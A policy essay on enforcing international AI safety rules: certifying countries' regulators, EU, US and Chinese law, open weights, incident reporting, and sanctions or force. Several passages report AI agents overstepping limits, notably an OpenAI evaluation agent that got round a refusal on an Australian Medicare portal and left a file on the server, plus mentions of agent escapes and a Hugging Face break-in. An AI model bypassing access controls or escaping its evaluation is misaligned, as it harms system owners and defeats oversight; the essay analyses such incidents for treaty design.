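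ICAO's auditors examine the regulator. They read the country's aviation law and check whether the regulator has enough qualified staff, inspects airlines before licensing them, and makes them fix the defects it finds. A country's score is the share of several hundred questions on which it satisfies the auditors, and the world average is about 70 per cent. Because a country can score well despite one dangerous gap, ICAO also issues a separate warning when a regulator lets an airline fly without meeting the minimum standards.

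ICAO can't ground airlines, so the penalty has to come from the countries they want to fly to. The FAA moves a country to "Category 2" if it finds that the country's regulator falls short of ICAO's standards. Airlines from that country may keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and American airlines must stop selling seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023, while travel was recovering from the pandemic, and changed its aviation law to get out. Thailand received an ICAO warning in June 2015 and an FAA downgrade that December. It set up a new regulator, which re-examined the country's airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

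Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague calculated that an airline passenger's risk of being killed fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The audits can explain at most part of this drop, because they began only in the 1990s and better aircraft, navigation and training explain much of it.

The audits did not prevent the worst regulatory failure in aviation of recent years, which was the FAA's own. In 2017 it approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the certification work to Boeing's staff, and regulators elsewhere largely relied on its approval. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, in March 2019. The FAA did so two days later, after most other regulators had acted. Nobody downgraded the United States, and an AI scheme of this type would rely on American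 regulators for most of the world's frontier developers.

Another weakness is that a government can only threaten to withdraw access that it still grants. In 2022, after Western sanctions, Russia re-registered hundreds of leased foreign aircraft as its own. ICAO issued a warning and the FAA downgraded the country, but the downgrade had almost no effect on Russian airlines because the United States had already closed its airspace to them. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so Beijing can't threaten either company with the loss of Chinese customers.

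### How banks turn a list into a penalty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 governments created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, so no parliament had to ratify it. According to Trager, its membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

Officials from other countries examine a government's laws and then visit to see whether they work, for instance whether prosecutors convict money launderers. A country with serious gaps usually gets a year to improve. If it doesn't, FATF puts it on a "grey list" with a plan of reforms and deadlines. The worst cases go on a black list, which in 2025 contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

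Banks then do most of the enforcing. A bank that mishandles a risky client can face fines of billions of dollars and lose the partner banks through which it clears dollar payments, so it may find it cheaper to refuse a customer from a listed country than to investigate them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6 per cent of its GDP on average. The true effect is uncertain because listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, but even half that reduction would concern a finance minister.

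By 2024 FATF had publicly listed more than 100 jurisdictions, and over 80 of them had made the reforms it wanted and left the lists. FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. The effect on criminals is much less clear. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 per cent of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. A government can leave the list largely by passing laws and setting up offices, and an AI list would tempt governments to do the same.

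FATF has also been more lenient with powerful countries. Its first list of uncooperative jurisdictions, in 2000, named 15, none of them a member at the time. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States their lowest rating for preventing anonymous ownership of companies, but FATF never put the country on the grey list. Congress passed a law to fix the problem in 2021, and in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. In 2021 India's foreign minister claimed credit for keeping Pakistan on the grey list, which hurt the list's reputation as a technical judgement.

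### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to frontier developers. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions, rather than companies or AI models, against minimum standards of oversight. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions. The scheme would not cover military AI.

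Companies would show their models and logs to their own country's regulator, so fewer secrets would cross borders than under an international inspectorate. Small countries that can't afford such a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

Each country would normally like to keep trading while the others bear the cost of a trade ban. Under this plan, a country that failed to write the ban into its law could lose its own certificate. Japan, for example, could not quietly keep buying from an uncertified country without risking its own exports. States would therefore have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, rather than to enforce them as is usual.

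This would probably work against a small country with one reckless developer. But if the organisation withdrew the American certificate, every member would have to give up OpenAI, Anthropic and Google or lose its own certificate. The members would all have a strong interest in changing the rule, and could do so at their next meeting.

The import ban would also be hard to apply to goods. A German firm might use an uncertified model to write the software in a washing machine, and nothing in the machine would show it. Customs officers would have to rely on the firm's declaration. Starting with AI services would be easier, because the seller and the model are usually known.

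Trade law leaves countries some room to make market access depend on AI certificates. The United States bans shrimp from countries that don't protect sea turtles as well as it does, and certifies the countries that do. In 1998 the World Trade Organization ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, because it treated some countries worse than others. The WTO upheld the ban in 2001, after the United States began accepting any programme of comparable effectiveness. AI certificates would have a better chance of surviving a challenge if regulators likewise based them on results and did not require every country to copy one law.

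In his *Foreign Affairs* essay of 3 December 2026, Trager proposes a lighter version. A summit or ministerial declaration would create the body, as one created FATF, and he thinks this could take only months. The standards could require states to make companies accept outside monitoring and safety evaluations, and to ensure that AI systems develop their own successors only under strict oversight that can halt the process. The body could revise its standards quickly, as FATF did within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. Members would trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards. The Netherlands could withhold chip-making machines from countries that did not, Germany could withhold optical equipment, and South Korea could withhold memory chips.

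Trager argues that compliance would be easy to check because laws are public. The body could learn whether American companies must report AI incidents by reading the law, without sending inspectors. But reading laws would show only whether a country had adopted the rules, not whether it enforced them. A country could pass the sample clause word for word and give its regulator only three employees to enforce it. Trager would also use data from cloud providers and information that leading developers agreed to share. These would help, but both would come from companies with an interest in the result.

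The body should therefore audit the regulator's work as well as the law. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that the aviation and financial bodies sometimes check how countries enforce their rules. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents by giving its two highest grades only to countries whose regulators have taken action. For the sample clause, auditors could check whether the regulator has chosen its own test situations, tried a stop mechanism on a working system, and followed up a violation until the company fixed it. As in aviation, failing the last check should bring a warning regardless of the overall score.

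### A coalition without the two leaders

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a Project Syndicate article in which Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose starting with countries that host no frontier developer. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa, EU members and others would make access to their combined market conditional on safety requirements. Developers would have to submit to testing before release and to independent audits. The coalition would share laboratories and incident reports, and would prepare common red lines for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

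These countries have a large market but little of the technology. Together they accounted for more than a quarter of world output in 2024. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the EU's share of global AI computing capacity at only about 5 per cent. A coalition that shut out American and Chinese models would have trouble replacing them. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes an adviser at an event in Ottawa in June, who said that "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition. Another participant reported that people working at American frontier developers wanted middle powers to do more.

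Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* draws the opposite conclusion and urges safety advocates to turn from global governance to national interests. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), Leicht has also argued that trying to constrain frontier development through middle powers' domestic law was always marginal and is now counterproductive. He thinks these countries should concentrate on how people use AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* takes a position in between, calling a collective effort "crucial" but advising that it stay modest and preserve members' bargaining power.

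The coalition would have to write most of its law from scratch. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the evaluation bodies could act on what they found. When these jurisdictions did prohibit something, they restricted what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Restrictions on use would seldom help against an agent that ignores a stop order, because no person told the agent to ignore it.

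Members would also need to accept one another's tests, or a developer might have to pay for 30,000 runs in each country. A useful indicator of a country's readiness to do this, included in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, is whether its accreditation body has joined an international arrangement for recognising certificates. Such arrangements already let a laboratory in one country test products for sale in another.

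### What the European Commission can do

The EU is the only member of this possible coalition that already has strong powers over developers. The AI Act lets the European Commission take several steps against them.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can first demand documents from a developer, including test results. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and can require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict the model's sale or order the developer to withdraw it. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

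The Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company therefore can't escape a penalty by keeping examiners out, which matters when a system's behaviour is hard to prove.

A developer with a turnover of 50 billion dollars could therefore have to pay up to 1.5 billion dollars. The 15 million euro figure matters only to companies with a turnover below 500 million euros. The two American state laws that regulate frontier developers most directly have much lower limits.

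| Law | Maximum fine for this developer | Time it needs to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 11 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| California's SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |

Even the European fine might not deter the company. If releasing a model before it is safe would bring an extra billion dollars of profit, a fine of 1.5 billion would make early release unprofitable on average only if the chance of paying it in full were above two in three. Losing access to the EU market is a stronger threat. If the EU provides a fifth of the company's turnover, a year's exclusion would cost it 10 billion dollars in sales, nearly seven times the maximum fine.

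The Act does not contain the sample clause, so the Commission could not fine a developer simply because its agent restored revoked access. It would have to show, for example, that the company had failed to assess or reduce the risk of losing control. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission has had these powers only since August, too short a time to judge how it will use them. Under the EU's law on online platforms, it opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and announced its first fine, of 120 million euros, two years later. A frontier developer may release several models in that time, so the power to restrict a model will matter more than the power to fine. It is also the power most likely to provoke the US government. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules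 he considered unfair to American companies.

National authorities in Europe have shown that a restriction can work quickly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. Those changes were cheap, but making a model less likely to deceive may take much longer and cost far more.

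### American and Chinese law

Trager's proposed body would find several partial rules in American law today. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the state's attorney general enforces it. In September California also passed laws creating a framework for independent audits of AI systems. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers of large frontier models to publish safety plans and report incidents, and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. A narrower 2025 Illinois law forbids companies from offering AI therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

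None of these laws requires a developer to prove that its system obeys a stop order. They may not last, because in December 2025 President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. This power would probably cover an online shop whose chatbot lied about refunds, but it does little about an agent that deceives its own developer.

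The federal government's main safety arrangements are voluntary. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may offer a new model to the government for up to 30 days before they release it more widely. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that broke its promise would face no legal penalty. The accord could still help a certifying body, because a company that already pays an outside auditor has less reason to oppose a law that requires one. But the body should not count a promise towards certification if the company can drop it when a competitor catches up.

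Some developers have asked for stronger oversight. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for a regulator modelled on the FAA. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks, including loss of control, and the regulator could block releases and impose fines based on revenue. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Amodei's version fits a certification scheme better, because other governments would want a regulator with the legal power to refuse approval. The 737 MAX shows the risk of letting a company's own staff do much of the certification work, as the FAA did with Boeing.

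The US government can already stop the release of an AI model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring export licences for certain Anthropic models and allowed their release only to specified partners. BetaKit reports that the government had completely halted a release. This shows that the United States could quickly enforce a treaty against its own companies. But export controls give the government wide discretion and contain no standard for deception or resistance to control, so foreign governments can learn little from them about what it will stop next.

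In China, officials must approve many AI products before the public can use them, a requirement that American law mostly lacks. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose public chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered with the national internet regulator. The authorities can have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

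That official mainly looks for illegal content and threats to social order. The 2023 measures don't cover research or internal use that offers no service to the public in China, so they wouldn't apply to a prototype like the one behind the July break-in. Lee, in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, sees an opportunity in China's new AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which emphasises safe and controllable AI. He argues that Beijing would have strong reasons to restrict systems that hacked state institutions or caused disorder. Earlier versions of the framework were non-binding guidance, so a certifying body would want to see how regulators apply the new one.

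### Open weights

Control over market access gives a regulator power over a company that wants to keep selling, but much less once anyone can download the company's model. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator restricted the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italian individuals and firms could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models and run them on their own computers.

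A regulator can forbid firms to use uncertified AI models. Banks, hospitals and cloud companies can be located and hold licences, so they could face penalties for running such a model, much as banks do for handling suspicious money. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) succeeded mostly through this kind of pressure on intermediaries. Penalties would keep an uncertified model out of a bank's assistant, but not off a student's laptop or a criminal's server.

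Enforcement also has to include rules on releasing model weights. A certified country could require testing before a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. The testers should assume that some users will remove the model's safeguards. If only some countries have such a rule, developers can publish from elsewhere, and anyone can then download the model. This is a strong argument for certifying countries rather than products, and for including China, since Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open-weight models.

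### Developers who give up a market

A company may withhold a product from a market rather than change it to meet the rules there. When Meta published its Llama 4 models in 2025, the licence for the multimodal ones, which process images as well as text, gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU. Excluding them meant that Meta did not have to change the models.

A larger coalition makes leaving less attractive. A developer that earns three billion dollars a year in profit from the EU will leave if compliance would cost it four billion, but it will stay and comply if the EU and its partners together bring in six billion. The cost of compliance also limits how much a coalition can demand. Strict rules on stop mechanisms would probably cost little enough for developers to stay, but a limit on deception that no current model can meet would drive every developer out.

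A developer may also comply in one market without changing what it does elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether the AI Act will influence companies worldwide, as Europe's privacy law did. One side argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. The other replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much.

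Each side is probably right about part of the sample clause. A developer can easily tell Europeans that they are talking to an AI system and not tell anyone else. Training a model to deceive less is expensive, so the developer would have reason to use the improved model everywhere. But it could get a better result in Europe by changing only the instructions it gives the model there, as the tests of Grok suggest. A coalition that wants models to be safer everywhere should test them under several sets of instructions, including those used in other markets.

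Controls on chips and other inputs reach developers who don't care about access to a particular market, though these controls have gaps too. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* points out that within a year of tighter American chip controls, China's SMIC was making the kind of advanced chips they were meant to prevent, for a Huawei phone, and concludes that capability "migrated rather than disappeared". This is a fair warning against relying on chip controls for decades, but it does not show that they are useless in the meantime, because making chips for a phone is much easier than making hundreds of thousands of the best AI chips.

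### Models that never reach a market

This approach is hardest to apply to a system that nobody sells. A buyer's threat to refuse the model behind the July break-in would have had no effect, because the model was unreleased. The AI Act has the same gap, since it generally does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market.

Regulators could close part of this gap by setting conditions on the company's conduct. The EU might allow OpenAI to sell its commercial models only if the company also followed the rules on prototypes in its own laboratories. Aviation regulators already do something similar when they assess an airline's maintenance and training as well as the aircraft that land at their airports. The EU would then need information about laboratories in California, and the US government might object to a European regulator supervising research there.

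Certification avoids that dispute, because the American regulator would supervise the laboratory and the international body would supervise the regulator. The international body's standard could require national law to cover internal use, as California's law already does in part. A company that sells nothing would then have to comply too. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started in 2024, said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. Customers cannot put pressure on such a company, but its home government and chip suppliers can.

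The scheme would then depend on how well the home regulator can monitor the laboratory, and on whether other countries would act if it ignored violations. The body's auditors should be able to watch a national regulator inspect a frontier developer, so that other countries don't wait for a crisis to consider whether they would act. The auditors would not need to handle the model or take anything away. If the United States or China refused even that, the other members would have good reason to withhold a certificate, regardless of the country's laws.

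## What happens when the limit is broken

Threatening a country's certificate may improve its laws over several years, but it doesn't help on the day a system breaks the limit. Someone has to report the violation and contain the damage, and investigators have to find out what happened and who was responsible. An authority then has to decide whether the treaty was broken, choose a penalty and say when the developer may resume. An incident in Australia in June 2026 shows how little of this exists today, even when the company admits what its agent did.

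### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June Canberra time (18 June in California), an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the government agency that runs the country's universal health insurance programme, Medicare. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian body. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, it was at first denied some information and then got round the restriction.

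The damage was small. The agent read parts of the portal's internal files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that the portal holds no private data about individuals. Still, a foreign company's software had entered a government computer, and neither the company nor the government noticed at the time.

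OpenAI found the breach on 11 August, while reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, and nobody at the agency looked at it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's Sam Altman about the delay and promised to investigate why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

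### Deception, resistance or neither

Nothing published so far suggests that the agent misled a person or falsified a record, so the sample clause's rules on deception would not apply. Its rules on resisting control come closer to applying, because the agent got round a refusal. But the clause protects restrictions set by an authorised person, meaning someone whom "the developer, the operator or the law has put in charge of controlling the system". Services Australia is in charge of its portal but not of OpenAI's agent, so its refusal is not one of those restrictions.

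Australia could argue that its law entitles the agency to restrict anyone who uses the portal, including an AI agent. OpenAI could reply that this would make every website owner a controller of every agent that visits. The case would be easier if OpenAI had told the agent to use only public sources. The company has said its models "took actions we did not intend", but this does not establish that it had forbidden them.

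I think OpenAI would probably win that argument, which means the clause has a gap.

 

It covers a system that breaks out of its developer's restrictions, but perhaps not one that breaks into somebody else's computer. A drafter could close the gap by adding to paragraph 1 that no system may act in this way:

> (e) gets round a restriction on access to a computer system without permission from whoever is in charge of that system.

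Developers could still run hacking tests in simulated networks, because the clause exempts tests whose effects stay inside the test. The exemption doesn't cover this test because it reached a real server.

### When the clock starts

California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours after the developer learns of an incident. The EU's AI Act requires a report "without undue delay". Its Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days after a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

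| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline counted from discovery (11 August) | Deadline counted from the event (18 June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 14 August | 21 June |
| EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 16 August | 23 June |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 26 August | 3 July |

OpenAI's email came after every date in the table, but the company probably broke none of these rules. California counts loss of control as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. New York's law, whose final text largely follows California's, doesn't take effect until January 2027. The EU's reporting duty applies to serious incidents, and reading a statistics portal's internal files may not qualify. Even if the rules had applied, OpenAI would have owed reports to officials in California, New York and Brussels, but not in Canberra.

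All three reporting deadlines run from when the company knows of the incident. OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 30 to report it, and only the 30 count toward the deadlines. A company can therefore avoid the duty to report by never reviewing its logs. If knowing means having confirmed the incident, a slow investigation also postpones the deadline. According to ITPro, OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts".

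Two deadlines would work better than a single one that starts at the event. Developers could have seven days to review the logs of any agent with internet access, then 72 hours to send a short first report of any sign of a violation, confirmed or not. Under this rule, Australia would have heard by 28 June. A single deadline starting at the event would also give companies a reason to look for violations, but they can't report what they haven't found, and it would punish a company that searches its old records and reports what it finds, as OpenAI did. The review would be expensive, because a program that wrongly flags one run in a million would produce 1,000 false alarms in a billion runs, and people would have to check each one.

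An earlier report might have mattered beyond Australia. On 28 June, OpenAI's agents had not yet begun the escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A complaint from a foreign government might have made the company examine its other agents more closely, though its staff had dismissed an internal alert the day before.

The report also has to reach someone who will act on it. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. A treaty would need a contact point in every member state, staffed day and night.

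### From containment to restart

The agent had presumably finished its task long before August, so containment would have meant suspending similar tests on the open internet, closing the weakness in the portal and looking for other victims. TechRadar reports that the agent may also have affected three other Australian bodies. OpenAI knew about the weakness for 30 days before Services Australia did, and the agency could not close it during that time. A first report should therefore tell the victim enough to protect itself, even if the company is still working out why its system misbehaved.

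The evidence was split between the agency, whose records could show what the agent had opened, and OpenAI, whose transcripts could show what instructions the agent had and how it got in. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. A company with more to hide would offer less, so a treaty should require companies to provide both.

Investigators then have to connect the intrusion to a system, which OpenAI did for them, and decide whether any state is responsible. The usual starting point is the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under these articles, a state is responsible for a private company's conduct if the company was exercising governmental powers, if the state directed or controlled the conduct, or if the state later adopted the conduct as its own. There is no sign that any of this happened here, so the United States is probably not responsible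 for what the agent did.

The US government could still be responsible for its own failure to act. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania liable for not warning British ships about mines in its waters. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that governments negotiating new AI agreements should not overlook existing law of this kind. That is sensible advice, but the word "knowingly" limits how far the Corfu Channel rule applies here, because nothing public shows that the US government knew of the breach before Australia did.

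The sample clause would require more of the United States, which would have to prohibit the conduct and enforce the prohibition. The United States would not be in breach if its regulators dealt promptly with a single violation, but it would be if they ignored one. If the agent ran on servers in a third country, each government might leave the matter to the other, so the treaty should give the main responsibility to the company's home state.

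The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a government that receives a complaint to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If Australia had complained on 24 September, the United States would have owed it an explanation by 29 September. Australia could then have gone to the Executive Council, where the United States could have blocked any finding against itself. An inspectorate that can publish its findings before a vote would be more useful to a country in Australia's position.

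Australia has set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone committed a crime. Prosecutors would have difficulty, because unauthorised access is generally an offence only if a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. A fine for late reporting would be much easier to justify, since both sides agree on the dates. The fine should be lower for a company that comes forward on its own, because otherwise the safest policy for the next company will be to say nothing.

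A treaty should let an outside examiner decide when the developer may resume, a decision OpenAI has so far made for itself. The examiner should have a deadline, so that an idle regulator can't keep a company closed. Clean test runs would be weak evidence that the problem is gone. If an agent breaks into a real server once in a million runs, the examiner needs about three million clean runs to show that the rate has fallen. She would learn more by checking whether the test network blocks all access to outside servers, and by trying to get past the block.

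### When a government is responsible

A government might protect a company that keeps running such agents, or run them itself. Fining the company won't help then, so the other members must put pressure on that government.

The mildest measure is to suspend benefits, such as a vote in the treaty body or access to shared technology. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the other members can also agree unanimously to suspend the treaty after a serious breach. This makes little sense for a limit on AI, since it would free every member to deploy systems that ignore stop orders.

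Denying chips does more harm to the violator. According to an op-ed in Persuasion, the most advanced designs come overwhelmingly from one American firm, Nvidia, and the world also depends on TSMC and ASML. Washington therefore has great influence over most countries, which have very little over it. But denial works slowly, because a state that already had 100,000 H100s could still complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days, on the slower of the earlier assumptions.

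States may ban visitors, cut aid or refuse to sell chips without breaking any law, unless they have promised otherwise. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal, such as withholding a tariff concession that a trade agreement guarantees. The 2001 articles allow it only in response to another state's breach. Australia would first have to ask the United States to comply and offer it negotiations, unless Australia had to act urgently to protect its rights. The measure would have to be proportionate and could not involve force, and Australia would have to lift it once the United States complied.

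The articles do not settle whether states that suffered no particular injury may join in. This matters for AI because a developer that ignores the limit may endanger everyone without harming any one country more than others. A treaty could settle the point by treating every member as injured, but it could not make members use the right. Australia, for example, relies on the United States for its defence and would hesitate to use the right against it.

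UN Security Council sanctions would bind every state, but the United States and China could each veto any aimed at themselves.

States could also punish individuals. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might extend crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence at the expense of everyone else. *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (Pearce, 2025) considers whether the International Criminal Court (ICC) has lessons for a treaty that halts AI development. The court's lack of a police force is discouraging. Mongolia, a member, did not arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in September 2024, despite the court's warrant for him. Neither the United States nor China is a member.

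### Using force

The draft treaty on superintelligence also provides for "protective actions". A member with credible evidence that anyone is building superintelligence, or is about to try, may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them in a military attack. The target can be a country that never joined the treaty or one that has left it. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members need not themselves enforce the ban against outsiders, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce it.

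Except in emergencies, the draft requires a member to try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before attacking. The attack must be proportionate, and the member may not use it to take territory or change a government. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. In Article XII of the version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, the Council would also report its review to a conference of all members. The draft by Scher and colleagues does not include that step.

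In October 2026, *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, a post on the legal blog Future of Citizenship, discussed how international law applies to using force to stop rogue AI. The main obstacle for the draft treaty is the UN Charter, which requires states to "refrain in their international relations from the threat or use of force" (quoted in Carayannis and Draper, 2022, *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*). The Charter makes exceptions for self-defence and for action authorised by the Security Council.

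The draft relies on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack. Many governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, but the traditional test requires a threat so immediate that it leaves no time to deliberate. A training run that takes months, and whose result nobody can predict, does not fit that test well. The draft also uses the word "imminently", but to describe the start of AI development rather than an attack.

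A treaty can't remove this obstacle by declaring that such strikes are not aggression, because under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter duties override their other treaties. Countries that join might arguably consent in advance to strikes on their own territory, but that consent wouldn't cover countries that stay out, and lawyers dispute how far it can go.

Another danger is a mistaken or dishonest attack. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. Under the draft, one government could judge the evidence by itself and attack. If that government were the United States or China, it could then block the Council's verdict.

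Scher and colleagues answer that states will act on a threat to their survival whatever a treaty says, so it is better to state the conditions for using force openly, which also warns potential violators. This argument has some merit if superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but very little if the violation is a chatbot that misleads bank customers. A treaty on deception and resistance to control should leave out force, because including it would deter states from joining and a threat to bomb a data centre over a misreported transfer would not be credible.

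### How likely detection must be

Let G be what a government gains by cheating undetected, L what it loses if caught, and p the probability that others catch it. On average, cheating brings

(1 − p)G − pL.

The expected value of cheating is negative only if p, the chance of detection, is greater than G/(G + L), where G is the gain from cheating undetected and L is the loss from being caught. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, the chance of detection must exceed 25 per cent to deter cheating. The three annual inspections that Moscow offered in 1963 had a 15 per cent chance of finding a secret test, so by this measure they would have deterred a cheat only if the loss was more than 5.7 times the gain. With Washington's seven inspections, a loss of 1.9 times the gain would have been enough.

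The condition becomes much harder to meet as the gain grows.

| Gain from cheating | Loss if caught | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 100 | 30 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 99.7% |

A government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance over its rivals would be in one of the last rows, where no inspectorate could achieve the necessary odds. Raising the penalty in proportion to the gain would keep the threshold at 25 per cent, but the last row would then require a penalty of 30,000, and states may have none that large.

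The formula also assumes that every cheat who is caught loses the gain and suffers the penalty. If only half do, because of a veto or a lack of resolve, the chance of detection in the first row has to exceed 50 per cent to deter cheating. If fewer than a quarter do, even certain detection isn't enough.

Scher challenges the idea that the gain from cheating is large in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. He argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builder along with everyone else. Suppose a government values success at 1,000 and catastrophe at −10,000. If it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, its expected gain is 900 − 1,000 = −100, so it has no reason to cheat. If it thinks the chance is 1 per cent, its expected gain is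 990 − 100 = 890, and if it would lose 30 by being caught, it will cheat unless the probability of detection is above about 97 per cent.

Much depends on what each government believes about the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that force may be required because some governments might press ahead without understanding the risk.

Violations of a limit on everyday deception are easier to deter. A government that lets its companies skip tests gains some money and perhaps a few months' lead. Moderate penalties and a moderate chance of detection could outweigh that gain, provided the other members actually impose the penalties.

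### Iran

Governments have tried nearly all of these measures on Iran. An exile group revealed secret nuclear sites there in August 2002. The IAEA's governing board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. The board's finding gave the sanctions a legal basis, but it did not stop Iran from enriching uranium. More than four years passed between the revelation and the first sanctions, longer than the time since OpenAI released GPT-4.

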